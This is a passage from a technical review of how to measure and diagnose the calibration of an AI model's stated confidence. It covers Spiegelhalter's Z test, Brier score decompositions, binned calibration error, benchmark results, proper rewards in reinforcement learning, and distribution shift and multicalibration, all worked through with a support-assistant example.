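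The normal approximation seems adequate for large batches. In a simulation in *Spiegelhalter's Z-test*, from the documentation of the calibration package calzone, a test with an intended false alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate of 4.9%. The approximation is less reliable for small batches. Koziol (2020), in *A Note on Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models with Copas Statistics*, simulated the same standardised Brier score with 10 to 80 forecasts per batch. The scores were skewed, so the approximation put the upper cut-offs too low. Very confident answers cause a similar problem even in larger batches, because the result then depends on a handful of errors. A simple remedy is to draw thousands of artificial sets of grades from the stated probabilities, compute Z for each and compare the real Z with those values.

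Repeated questions are a bigger problem in practice. If the 1,000 answers above were really 250 answers, each logged four times with the same grade, the true standard deviation would be twice as large and Z would be only 1.6.

Z grows with the amount of data, like the standardised score for a long text. With 100,000 answers stated at 0.9, an accuracy of 89.7% gives a Z of 3.2, so an operator should report the mean excess next to Z.

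### Faults that the test misses

Z misses the same kinds of miscalibration as the mean excess. If the assistant states 0.5 for every answer, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the test gives no result.

Opposite errors can also cancel. Suppose the assistant states 0.9 for 500 answers, of which 420 are right, and 0.7 for another 500, of which 410 are right. The 0.9 group has 30 fewer right answers than expected, which adds 30 × 0.8 = 24 to the numerator of Z. The 0.7 group has 60 more than expected, which subtracts 60 × 0.4 = 24. Z is therefore zero, although the stated confidence is almost useless because the two groups are right 84% and 82% of the time. The logarithmic version gives 0.88, so it does not detect the miscalibration either.

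An operator can find this fault by computing Z separately for each range of confidence. Z is 4.5 for answers given with 0.9 confidence and −5.9 for those given with 0.7. Testing each topic separately can also reveal overconfidence about ovens that underconfidence about kettles would otherwise hide. Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so each test needs a stricter cut-off.

Koziol shows that cancellation can happen even when every forecast is wrong in the same direction, because the weight changes sign at 0.5. If forecasts are spread evenly on both sides of 0.5 and every event is five percentage points more likely than stated, their contributions to Z cancel. This matters for forecasts like the firm's estimate that a message reports a faulty product, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one of Koziol's simulations, all the forecasts were between 0.5 and 0.95 and too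 low by 0.05, and Z became strongly negative. Operators should therefore look for large negative values as well as large positive ones.

A simple companion check is the unweighted average of p − y. It counts errors at 0.5 and is not affected by the change of sign, although overconfidence in one group can still cancel underconfidence in another. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, call a zero average "global balance" and point out that it is weaker than calibration.

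Koziol also studied a test based on the per-answer ratio in the last column of the weight table. Its values varied widely under some of the faults he simulated, and he expected the plain Brier version to detect those faults better.

### Reading the test in reverse

A high Z means that forecasts and outcomes disagree, which is usually taken as a sign that the forecasts are bad. *Predicating Predictivity* (Regan, 2019) proposes treating it as a sign that the outcomes are abnormal instead. Regan's system for detecting computer-assisted cheating at chess estimates how likely a human player of a given rating is to choose each possible move. If those estimates are trustworthy and a player's moves still give a very high Z, the moves are outside the range of normal human play, and a computer may have supplied them.

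A chess position usually offers more than two moves, so Regan uses the Brier rule summed over all outcomes. If qᵢ is the probability of move i and the player chooses move r, the excess inaccuracy is

2 · (q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ² − qᵣ).

The excess is positive whenever Weaver's index for the chosen move is above 1. The same formula works for an assistant that assigns probabilities to the options of a multiple-choice question.

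The reversed test works only if the forecasts are right or have known errors that the analyst can correct. Regan's model had a known bias in its estimates of how often players choose particular weaker moves. Regan planned to treat the gap between estimated and true probabilities as random noise, and to adjust the size of that noise until Z averaged zero over a large set of training games at each rating level. The result depends on the assumed form of the noise. Regan listed six candidate forms in the post without choosing one, then favoured one in a later update after more runs, but the method was still in development and had not been validated as a test for cheating.

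The firm's operator also can't tell from Z alone whether the forecaster or the people it forecasts are at fault, because the formula is the same in both cases. A Z of 3.2 could mean that the assistant has always been overconfident, or that customers started asking harder questions last week. Regan's training games provide evidence that his model fits normal play, and graded answers from a reference period can do the same for the operator's assistant. If Z was close to zero in that period and the assistant hasn't changed since, long-standing overconfidence is a poor explanation for a high Z now.

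### Calibration loss and refinement loss

An operator who finds miscalibration will want to know how much better the scores would be without it. The mean excess does not measure this. A single forecast's expected penalty can be split into a part due to unavoidable uncertainty and a part due to a wrong probability, and statisticians extend this split to a whole batch to calculate the improvement.

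Group the answers by their stated probability p, and let π be the share of right answers in each group. Then

mean Brier penalty = mean of (p − π)² + mean of π(1 − π).

The first term is the calibration loss, also called reliability, which would vanish if the assistant stated π instead of p. The second term is the refinement loss, which would remain even after perfect recalibration. Allan Murphy popularized this kind of split for the Brier score, and DeGroot and Fienberg extended it to every strictly proper rule for yes/no events. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved it for any finite number of outcomes. Under the logarithmic rule, the calibration loss is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence and the refinement loss an entropy.

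Suppose 490 of 600 answers stated at 0.9 are right, so π is 0.8167. The mean Brier penalty is 0.157, and we can split it in two ways:

| Split | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| By what the assistant implied | Expected inaccuracy, p(1 − p) = 0.090 | Mean excess inaccuracy = 0.067 |
| By what happened | Refinement loss, π(1 − π) = 0.150 | Calibration loss, (p − π)² = 0.007 |

The mean excess is almost ten times the calibration loss. The excess is the gap between the mean penalty of 0.157 and the 0.090 expected if the assistant's stated probability of 0.9 were right. Most of that gap remains after recalibration, because answers that are right 82% of the time are harder to predict than answers that are right 90% of the time. Restating 0.9 as 0.82 therefore lowers the mean penalty only to 0.150. Under the logarithmic rule, the mean excess is 0.183 and the calibration loss is 0.032.

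Halving the gap between p and π halves the mean excess but cuts the calibration loss to a quarter. The excess is therefore better for detecting small faults, while the calibration loss is a better estimate of how much a repair would improve the score. The excess can also be zero when the calibration loss is not. In the batch where Z was exactly zero, the calibration loss was 0.009, more than in the 600 answers just described.

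Bröcker splits the refinement loss further, into uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is the penalty for always stating the overall share of right answers, and resolution is how much that penalty falls when the system distinguishes easy answers from hard ones. In the support assistant example, one calibrated confidence system states 0.8 every time and the other states 0.95 or 0.20. Both have an uncertainty of 0.16 and no calibration loss. The second has a resolution of 0.09, so its mean penalty was 0.07 instead of 0.16.

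Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the refinement loss by its cause. Part of it is uncertainty that nobody could remove with the available inputs, and the rest, the grouping loss, arises because the confidence score gives the same value to cases that the inputs could have separated. In their example, half the cases have a 0.9 chance of the event and half have a 0.1 chance, but the forecast is 0.5 for all of them. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier penalty of 0.25 consists of 0.09 unavoidable uncertainty and 0.16 grouping loss. Adjusting the stated numbers can't reduce the grouping loss, so the firm would need a better way of producing confidence scores.

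All these splits require several answers with the same stated probability. If every probability is different, each group contains one answer, π is always 0 or 1, and the calibration loss appears to be the entire penalty. As Lane notes, this is rarely a problem for human forecasters, who tend to use round figures. It may not be a problem for an assistant that states 80%, 90% or 95% either, but it does affect confidence taken from token probabilities.

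### Binned calibration error

Researchers usually handle this problem by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence. The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, then average these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. They typically use ten bins of equal width.

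The next table compares ECE with the other measures, using the Brier rule.

| Batch | Z | Mean excess | Calibration loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 0.9, of which 870 right | 3.2 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 600 at 0.9, of which 490 right | 6.8 | 0.067 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| 500 at 0.9, of which 420 right, and 500 at 0.7, of which 410 right | 0 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 at 0.5, of which 700 right | No result | 0 | 0.040 | 0.20 |

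ECE detects the two faults that Z misses, because opposite errors in different bins cannot cancel and errors at 0.5 count fully. Lane cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately spoiled a classifier's calibration. Spiegelhalter's test gave weaker evidence of the fault than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which, like ECE, compares groups of forecasts with their outcomes.

However, ECE tends to be too high because chance differences within a bin count as error in either direction. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected ECE is about 0.03 with ten bins and about 0.10 with 100 bins. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes how this bias can differ between models and distort comparisons, and proposes a corrected estimate that subtracts an approximation of the bias.

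Wide bins cause the opposite bias, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that ECE can therefore be too high or too low in a finite sample, and that using more bins does not always help. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives an upper bound on the total bias that shrinks with the cube root of the number of graded test answers, even with the best number of bins, so reducing the bound tenfold would take a thousand times as many answers.

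Some recent studies replace the bins with a smooth curve. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a smoothed calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. An operator could reasonably use the same three measures and add Z, a test that needs no bins and has a known false alarm rate.

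### Measurements of current models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model chose one of four options and stated a probability that it was right. The team ran every question three times.

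| Respondent | Mean Brier penalty |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing with a stated 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

The human row is only a rough guide because it comes from a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Companies have also released newer models since then.

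ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a lower Brier score as better calibration, but the score also includes refinement loss. They call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model, yet their own comparison of average confidence with accuracy shows that it was underconfident on all four types of question. Its low penalty must owe a lot to separating right answers from wrong ones.

The random baseline of 0.1875 is also misleading, because a perfectly calibrated model can do worse. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% has a penalty of 0.21. Guessing at random and stating 25% gets a lower penalty only because it is easier to predict whether a random guess will be wrong. So the five of 15 models that did worse than the baseline aren't necessarily severely miscalibrated. The evidence is clearer for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because refinement loss can never exceed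 0.25, so at least 0.117 of its 0.367 penalty must be calibration loss.

Stated confidence is not always informative. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher on wrong answers. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so it was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. This was a case study of one unusual task, and the ConfidenceBench results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that confidence can be informative elsewhere. A firm should check whether confidence is informative on its own questions, because recalibration cannot fix a score with no resolution.

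*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) suggests that much of the miscalibration of instruction-tuned models comes from overconfidence when they assess their own answers. If so, an operator who measures a model's confidence by asking it whether an answer is true or false may get a different value depending on whether the answer is presented as the model's own.

### Reinforcement learning and proper rewards

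Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models to reason. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that such training optimises accuracy, which is not a strictly proper score, so the resulting model will probably be overconfident.

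Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a reward that includes a proper score. Their model writes an answer and a confidence, and its reward is

1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the Brier penalty for the confidence.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability, so the model doesn't have to give up accuracy to be calibrated.

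The logarithmic rule fails in this role, although it is strictly proper. An answer with probability p of being right would have an expected reward of p minus the entropy, which is −0.19 when p is 0.5. A certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would get 0. Training would therefore favour deliberately wrong answers whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that the scheme works for any proper rule with a suitable bound on its penalties.

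They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from some questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets. "Separate classifier" below means a second model trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right.

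| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty removed nearly all the measured miscalibration on familiar questions without requiring a second model, and it lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, the ECE was half that of ordinary training but still large at 0.21, so an operator can't assume that calibration learned on one kind of question carries over to another.

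In the second row, ordinary training left an ECE of 0.37 where 37% of answers were wrong and 0.46 where 46% were wrong. The Brier penalties were also 0.37 and 0.46, and the AUROC was 0.50, or chance. A model that stated 100% for every answer would get exactly these figures. Damani and colleagues' claim that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration is true of the other datasets but not of the training task, where ECE improved from 0.53 to 0.37, apparently because the model got more answers right while remaining almost completely confident.

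Spiegelhalter's test also fails when a model states probabilities of 100%. When p is 1, the expected penalty and its variance are both zero, so a batch containing only such answers gives no valid Z. A single wrong answer is enough to disprove a stated probability of 100%, so an operator should count errors among these answers separately. Capping the stated probabilities at, say, 99% makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends on the cap.

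The base model's ECE of 0.53 does not contradict the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models. They measured confidence by the agreement among sampled answers given without written reasoning, whereas Damani and colleagues asked the model to state a number after reasoning.

The results in *Beyond Binary Rewards* come from one fairly small model, but other work is consistent with them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites a 2026 study by Xie and colleagues, who found that training on likelihood tends to produce calibrated confidence, while several common reward-optimisation methods produce overconfidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also combines a correctness reward with the Brier score, and uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning as well as at the end.

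Not every reward designed for calibration is proper. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that one recent proposal penalises the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and another rewards ranking right answers above wrong ones. Neither necessarily encourages a model to state its true probability. Even if a vendor says it trained a model for calibration, the model's stated probabilities therefore still need to be checked against graded answers, particularly if the assistant carries out long tasks. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier calibration training of this kind dealt with single answers, not with whether a task of many steps would eventually succeed.

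## Why one rise in inaccuracy can have several causes

Suppose the appliance firm's operator grades a sample of answers every month and finds that the mean Brier penalty has risen from 0.105 to 0.165. Excess inaccuracy is actual minus expected inaccuracy, so the rise splits exactly:

change in mean penalty = change in expected inaccuracy + change in mean excess inaccuracy.

Whether every change in expected inaccuracy comes from harder questions, and every change in the excess from miscalibration, depends on how good the probabilities were within each kind of question.

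### Three cases

In these invented cases, 90% of the questions in the reference month are about billing and 10% are technical.

*Known difficulty.* The assistant assigns a confidence of 0.9 to billing answers and 0.6 to technical ones, and both match its actual accuracy. The expected penalties are 0.09 and 0.24. Billing questions make up 90% of traffic, so the mean penalty is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.105. The firm then launches its ovens, and technical questions grow to half of the traffic. The mean rises to 0.165, but the excess is zero in both months because the assistant's confidence still matches its accuracy on each type of question.

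Inaccuracy can also rise because the correct answers change. The same assistant gets the same 90/10 mix, but the firm changes its billing rules. Accuracy on billing falls from 0.9 to 0.8167, while the assistant still states 0.9 confidence. The mean penalty is again 0.165. Expected inaccuracy stays at 0.105, so the whole rise of 0.06 is excess.

A different assistant states the same confidence, 0.9, for every answer. It is right 93.33% of the time on billing questions and 60% of the time on technical questions, or 90% overall, so it is calibrated. When technical questions grow to half of the traffic, its accuracy falls to 76.67% and its mean penalty rises from 0.090 to 0.197. Expected inaccuracy stays at 0.090, which leaves an excess of 0.107 even though only the inputs changed.

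| Case | What changed | Mean penalty | Expected inaccuracy | Mean excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known difficulty | Mix of questions | 0.105 → 0.165 | 0.105 → 0.165 | 0 → 0 |
| Changed answers | Correct answers on billing | 0.105 → 0.165 | 0.105 → 0.105 | 0 → 0.060 |
| Uniform confidence | Mix of questions | 0.090 → 0.197 | 0.090 → 0.090 | 0 → 0.107 |

An operator who took excess as a sign of changed answers would be right about the new billing rules. With the uniform-confidence assistant, they would search the firm's documents for an outdated rule that doesn't exist. The split separates input shift from miscalibration only if the probabilities were calibrated within each kind of input, not just over the reference month as a whole.

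Suppose the uniform-confidence assistant keeps its 90/10 mix, but new rules cut its accuracy on billing from 93.33% to 78.52%. Its overall accuracy falls to 76.67%, as it did after the oven launch, and it still states 0.9 every time. A log of only stated probabilities and grades would therefore follow the same distribution in both cases, and no scoring rule or calibration test could tell them apart from that log, however many entries it had. To distinguish them, the operator also has to record what each question was about.

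The excess of 0.107 again overstates how much the wrong probabilities added to the penalty. The penalty would have risen from 0.080 to 0.151 even if the assistant had stated the true probability for each kind of question, so harder questions account for 0.071 of the rise and the wrong probabilities for only 0.036.

### When calibration survives an input shift

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the exact condition under which an input shift leaves calibration unchanged. At every level of confidence, the model's true probability of being right, averaged over all the inputs that receive that confidence, must be the same before and after the shift.

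In the known-difficulty case, every answer given with 0.6 confidence is technical and every answer given with 0.9 confidence is about billing, so changing the mix of questions cannot alter the average accuracy at either level. In the uniform-confidence case, the average accuracy of answers given with 0.9 confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.767. Requiring average accuracy at each confidence level to stay the same is a much weaker condition than requiring the inputs to stay the same. It also allows a model to be equally miscalibrated before and after a shift. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the model states 0.75 in both periods for cases with a true probability of 0.5.

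Nobody observes the true probability for a single input. Dong and colleagues estimate it by training an extra output layer on the original model. An operator who checks the condition this way relies on that layer being accurate on the new inputs, and verifying that accuracy is close to the original problem.

### Signatures of four causes

With a reference period, a record of the kind of each input and enough grades for each kind, the operator can look for these patterns:

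| Cause | Mix of inputs | Expected inaccuracy | Overall mean excess | Excess within each kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift, with probabilities right within each kind | Changes | Usually changes | Stays near zero | Near zero in both periods |
| Conditional shift | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes | Changes for the kinds affected |
| Long-standing miscalibration | Stays the same | Stays the same | Already away from zero | Away from zero in both periods |
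| Hidden miscalibration exposed by input shift | Changes | May stay the same | Moves away from zero | Already away from zero, and stays the same |

The last column matters most. For the uniform-confidence assistant, the Brier excess is −0.027 on billing questions and 0.240 on technical questions in both months. These values cancel when 90% of questions are about billing and 10% are technical, but not when the split is 50/50.

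Long-standing miscalibration does not cause a rise by itself, but an operator without earlier grades may mistake it for a recent change.

The table applies only if one thing changed and the model stayed the same. An anchor set can be used to check whether the model changed. When several causes act at once, their patterns combine. Text surprisal can help reveal some changes in the mix of inputs, but not all, and the mean excess misses the same problems within one kind of input as it does across all answers.

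### Grouping loss

The uniform-confidence assistant gives the same probability to questions of different difficulty, which causes grouping loss. In the reference month, its penalty of 0.090 consists of 0.080 unavoidable uncertainty, 0.010 grouping loss and no calibration loss, so calibration checks cannot detect the fault. After the oven launch, the unavoidable uncertainty is 0.151, the grouping loss is 0.028 and the calibration loss is 0.018. Calibration checks can now detect the fault because the shift made it produce calibration loss as well.

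In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) showed how to estimate a minimum for the grouping loss without knowing the true probabilities. They use a decision tree to divide answers with similar confidence into regions based on the model's internal activations, then compare accuracy across the regions. They fit the tree on half of the data and measure accuracy on the other half, so that fitting noise doesn't create false differences, and then correct for the remaining chance variation. The result is only a minimum because the method doesn't count differences within a region.

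BART, an older language model, was fine-tuned to decide whether a question belonged to a given topic. It showed no evidence of grouping loss on the five topics used for fine-tuning but clear evidence on five new ones. As the theory predicts, recalibration did not remove the grouping loss. Image classifiers gave a similar result, with little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs but substantial loss on paintings, toys and tattoos of the same objects. An operator can therefore find no grouping loss in the reference period and still find it after a shift, because the reference data lacked the inputs that would have revealed it.

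Grouping loss also occurs in generated answers. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for people's birth dates and measured its confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. Confidence matched accuracy closely overall and satisfactorily for Americans and French people, but it was badly wrong for almost all groups of Indian and Chinese people. If a service using this model gained many users in India, its calibration would probably worsen even if the model and the correct answers stayed the same.

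The estimated grouping loss on these questions was less than 2% of the mean Brier penalty. This estimate is a lower bound, and even the exact loss can look harmless when the affected group is small. If an assistant is overconfident by 30 percentage points on 2% of its traffic, its mean penalty rises by only 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018.

### A fault created by a filter

Hidden differences spoiled calibration in a commercial advertising system. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied a Microsoft model that estimates the probability that an advertisement is relevant to a search. The model's scores were well calibrated when it produced them, with an ECE of 0.016 in one region and 0.019 in another. Filters then removed some of the advertisements before an auction. For the remaining advertisements, the ECE was 0.078 and 0.081, although their scores had not changed.

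To find the cause, Somani and colleagues split the average of outcome minus score among the survivors into three parts. Inherited error was there before the filter. Composition shift arises when the filter changes how many advertisements have each score. Residual shift arises when the filter keeps advertisements that are more or less relevant than others with the same score. In percentage points, the results were:

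| Region | Inherited error | Composition shift | Residual shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −7.5 | −7.3 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −7.0 | −7.8 |

Almost all of the error was residual shift. The filters used information that the score lacked, and the advertisements that passed them were less relevant than their scores implied. The uniform-confidence assistant has the same pattern, with a residual shift of −13.3 points and no inherited error or composition shift.

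Somani and colleagues prove that a calibrated score stays calibrated after filtering if passing the filter adds no information about the outcome beyond the score. The appliance firm could therefore send low-confidence questions to human staff without harming the calibration of the rest. If it sent questions from business customers to staff instead, it would need to recheck calibration on the remaining questions.

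The diagnosis is convincing partly because both samples came from the same system and used the same definition of relevance. Comparing two months is less conclusive, since a change in which answers are correct would also appear as residual shift.

### Calibration within groups

An operator can use multicalibration to repair hidden miscalibration before a shift exposes it. Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. For example, a billing question in French could belong to both a "billing" group and a "French" group.

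For each combination of a group and a stated probability, one standard procedure multiplies the combination's share of all answers by the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed accuracy. It then replaces the stated probability with the observed accuracy in the combination with the largest product, and repeats until the gaps are small. Each replacement lowers the mean Brier penalty on the data used by exactly that product.

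For the uniform-confidence assistant, the procedure starts with the technical questions, which have a value of 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009, and changes their confidence from 0.9 to 0.6. It then changes the confidence for billing questions from 0.9 to 0.9333, which lowers the penalty by another 0.001. Together these changes remove the entire grouping loss of 0.010. The repaired assistant will have no excess at 50/50 or any other mix of the two kinds, as long as accuracy within each kind stays the same.

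Topic may not be the most useful way to group answers. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) multicalibrated confidence scores for Qwen3-8B's answers by topic. Among computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80%, they then compared those whose written reasoning considered several plausible answers with the rest.

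| Computer-security answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Other answers | 76.4% | 90.6% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the answers came with hesitant reasoning. If harder questions raised that share to 80%, accuracy would fall to about 58% while confidence stayed near 76%. Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier penalty by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions, compared with topic groups alone. The method depends on features of the text keeping the same statistical relationship with errors, which a model update could change. The written reasoning does not have to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

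Theoretical work supports the link between multicalibration and input shift. *HappyMap* (2023) describes a result by Kim and colleagues showing that a predictor multicalibrated for a chosen family of possible shifts can give estimates about as good as those from the best reweighting in that family, even without access to the new inputs during training. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), such predictors have matched and often beaten standard reweighting in recent work.

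These results do not cover every shift. If the firm treats "technical" as one group and the questions move from kettles to ovens, the mix changes inside the group, and calibration for the group as a whole does not guarantee calibration after the change. Conditional shift, in which the link between inputs and outcomes changes, is even harder to protect against. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that this protection requires groups defined by inputs and outcomes together. The groups must include the ways the link might change, which a firm can hardly specify for a return policy it has not yet written.

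Small groups also need enough graded answers. Among 1,000 randomly chosen answers, a kind of question that makes up 2% of the traffic will appear about 20 times, so the standard error of the model's accuracy on it will be about 11 points. The operator can grade more answers from rare groups, then weight the groups by their true shares of traffic when calculating overall figures.

### Reweighting the reference errors

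After inaccuracy rises, an operator can calculate how much of the rise the new mix of questions would have caused by itself. The operator weights each graded answer from the reference period by its question type's new share divided by its old share. If technical questions grow from 10% to 50% and billing questions shrink from 90% to 50%, each technical answer gets a weight of 5 and each billing answer a weight of 0.56. The weighted mean of the penalties is the penalty to expect if only the mix has changed.

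| Case | Reference mean | Reference mean at the new mix | New mean | Due to the mix | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known difficulty | 0.105 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.060 | 0 |
| Changed answers | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.165 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Uniform confidence | 0.090 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.107 | 0 |

Reweighting gives the right diagnosis in all three cases, even where the probabilities were wrong from the start, because it uses past errors rather than the model's confidence. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the general result that, under a pure input shift, the weighted mean of any penalty in the reference data equals its mean in the new data if every kind of input in the new data also occurs in the reference data.

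A remainder suggests conditional shift but does not prove it, because some of it may be chance. In the changed-answers case, with 1,000 graded answers in each month, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 0.012, so a remainder of 0.06 is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 answers in each month, the standard error is 0.038, and the same remainder could easily be chance. Wrong weights or a change within a kind of question, such as the move from kettles to ovens, can also leave a remainder.

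Large weights make the estimate unstable. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the 90/10 example, 1,000 reference answers have an effective sample size of 360. If technical questions had made up only 1% of the reference period, it would be about 40, because ten technical answers would carry half of the total weight.

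If the new questions never appeared in the reference period, there are no past errors on them to reweight. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles partial overlap by defining a shared distribution that contains only inputs found in both periods. The change in the mean penalty then has three parts: the effect of moving from the reference inputs to the shared ones, the change in errors on the shared inputs, and the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the new ones.

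Suppose the well-informed assistant from the known-difficulty case now gets 40% billing questions, 40% technical questions and 20% questions about a new subscription, with a mean penalty of 0.30 on the subscription questions. The overall mean is 0.192. An equal mix of billing and technical questions can serve as the shared distribution. Moving to that mix raises the mean by 0.060, from 0.105 to 0.165, even though errors on these questions have not changed. The subscription questions add the other 0.027. The operator can't tell whether the assistant has become worse at those, because it had never answered any before.

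Real messages rarely repeat, so an operator without clear categories has to estimate the weights. A common method is to train a classifier to distinguish new messages from reference messages. With equal numbers of each, a reference message to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. But if the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, every reference message gets a weight near zero, and the weights are useless.

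### An audit of language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab tested these ideas on language models that act as judges. A judge reads a question and another model's answer, then states the probability that the answer is correct. Their audit covered 13 judges and eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and computer code. For each pair of tasks, they learned a correction to the judge's probabilities on one task and tested it on the other, for a total of 1,176 transfers.

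They first built artificial shifts with known causes to check that reweighting worked. The figures below are mean Brier penalties after Platt scaling, a standard correction that adjusts the level and spread of the probabilities.

| Change | No reweighting | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift designed to need reweighting | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild input shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
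| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of task | 0.362 | 0.362 | – |

As the theory predicts, reweighting worked on the input shift that needed it and did not help with conditional shift. It also made no difference when the task really changed, but this is little evidence that the correct answers follow different rules in different tasks. The classifier that estimated the weights could separate the tasks almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0, so the test lacked the overlap it needed to detect conditional shift. Afrin and Shihab used word counts to represent the questions, and another representation might find more overlap.

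Their weights also show how effective sample size, a routine check, can mislead. After the usual capping of the largest weights, its median was 23.9 out of 24, which looks ideal but only means that the reference questions had nearly equal weights. This can happen when the two sets are alike or when they have nothing in common, so an operator should also check how well the classifier separates them.

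The next table compares several corrections on the 448 main transfers. Temperature scaling has a single setting, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. A negative change is an improvement over the judge's original probabilities.

| Correction | Grades from the new task | Change in Brier penalty | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another task | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
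| Platt scaling, reweighted | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, adjusted for label shift | 0 | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling from another task | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from the seven other tasks | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling on the new task | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling on the new task | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise that harm occurs in 9% of transfers with 16 grades from the new task, compared with 34% with Platt scaling from another task. That comparison changes both the data and the method. With temperature scaling on both sets of data, harm falls only from 13% to 9%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The benefit of the 16 grades is much clearer for Platt scaling.

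The mean penalty before correction was also very poor, at 0.414, while stating 0.5 for every answer would give 0.25. The best correction only lowers the mean to about 0.243, so these judges' confidence still contained little useful information. Temperature scaling may have done well mainly because it can pull overconfident probabilities towards 0.5.

Most of the judges were small, and each task had only 40 questions. The one frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, started with a better penalty of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened this by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 grades from the new task improved it by 0.052. This is consistent with the idea that a correction learned on another task does more harm when the original probabilities are good, but one judge is too little evidence to establish it.

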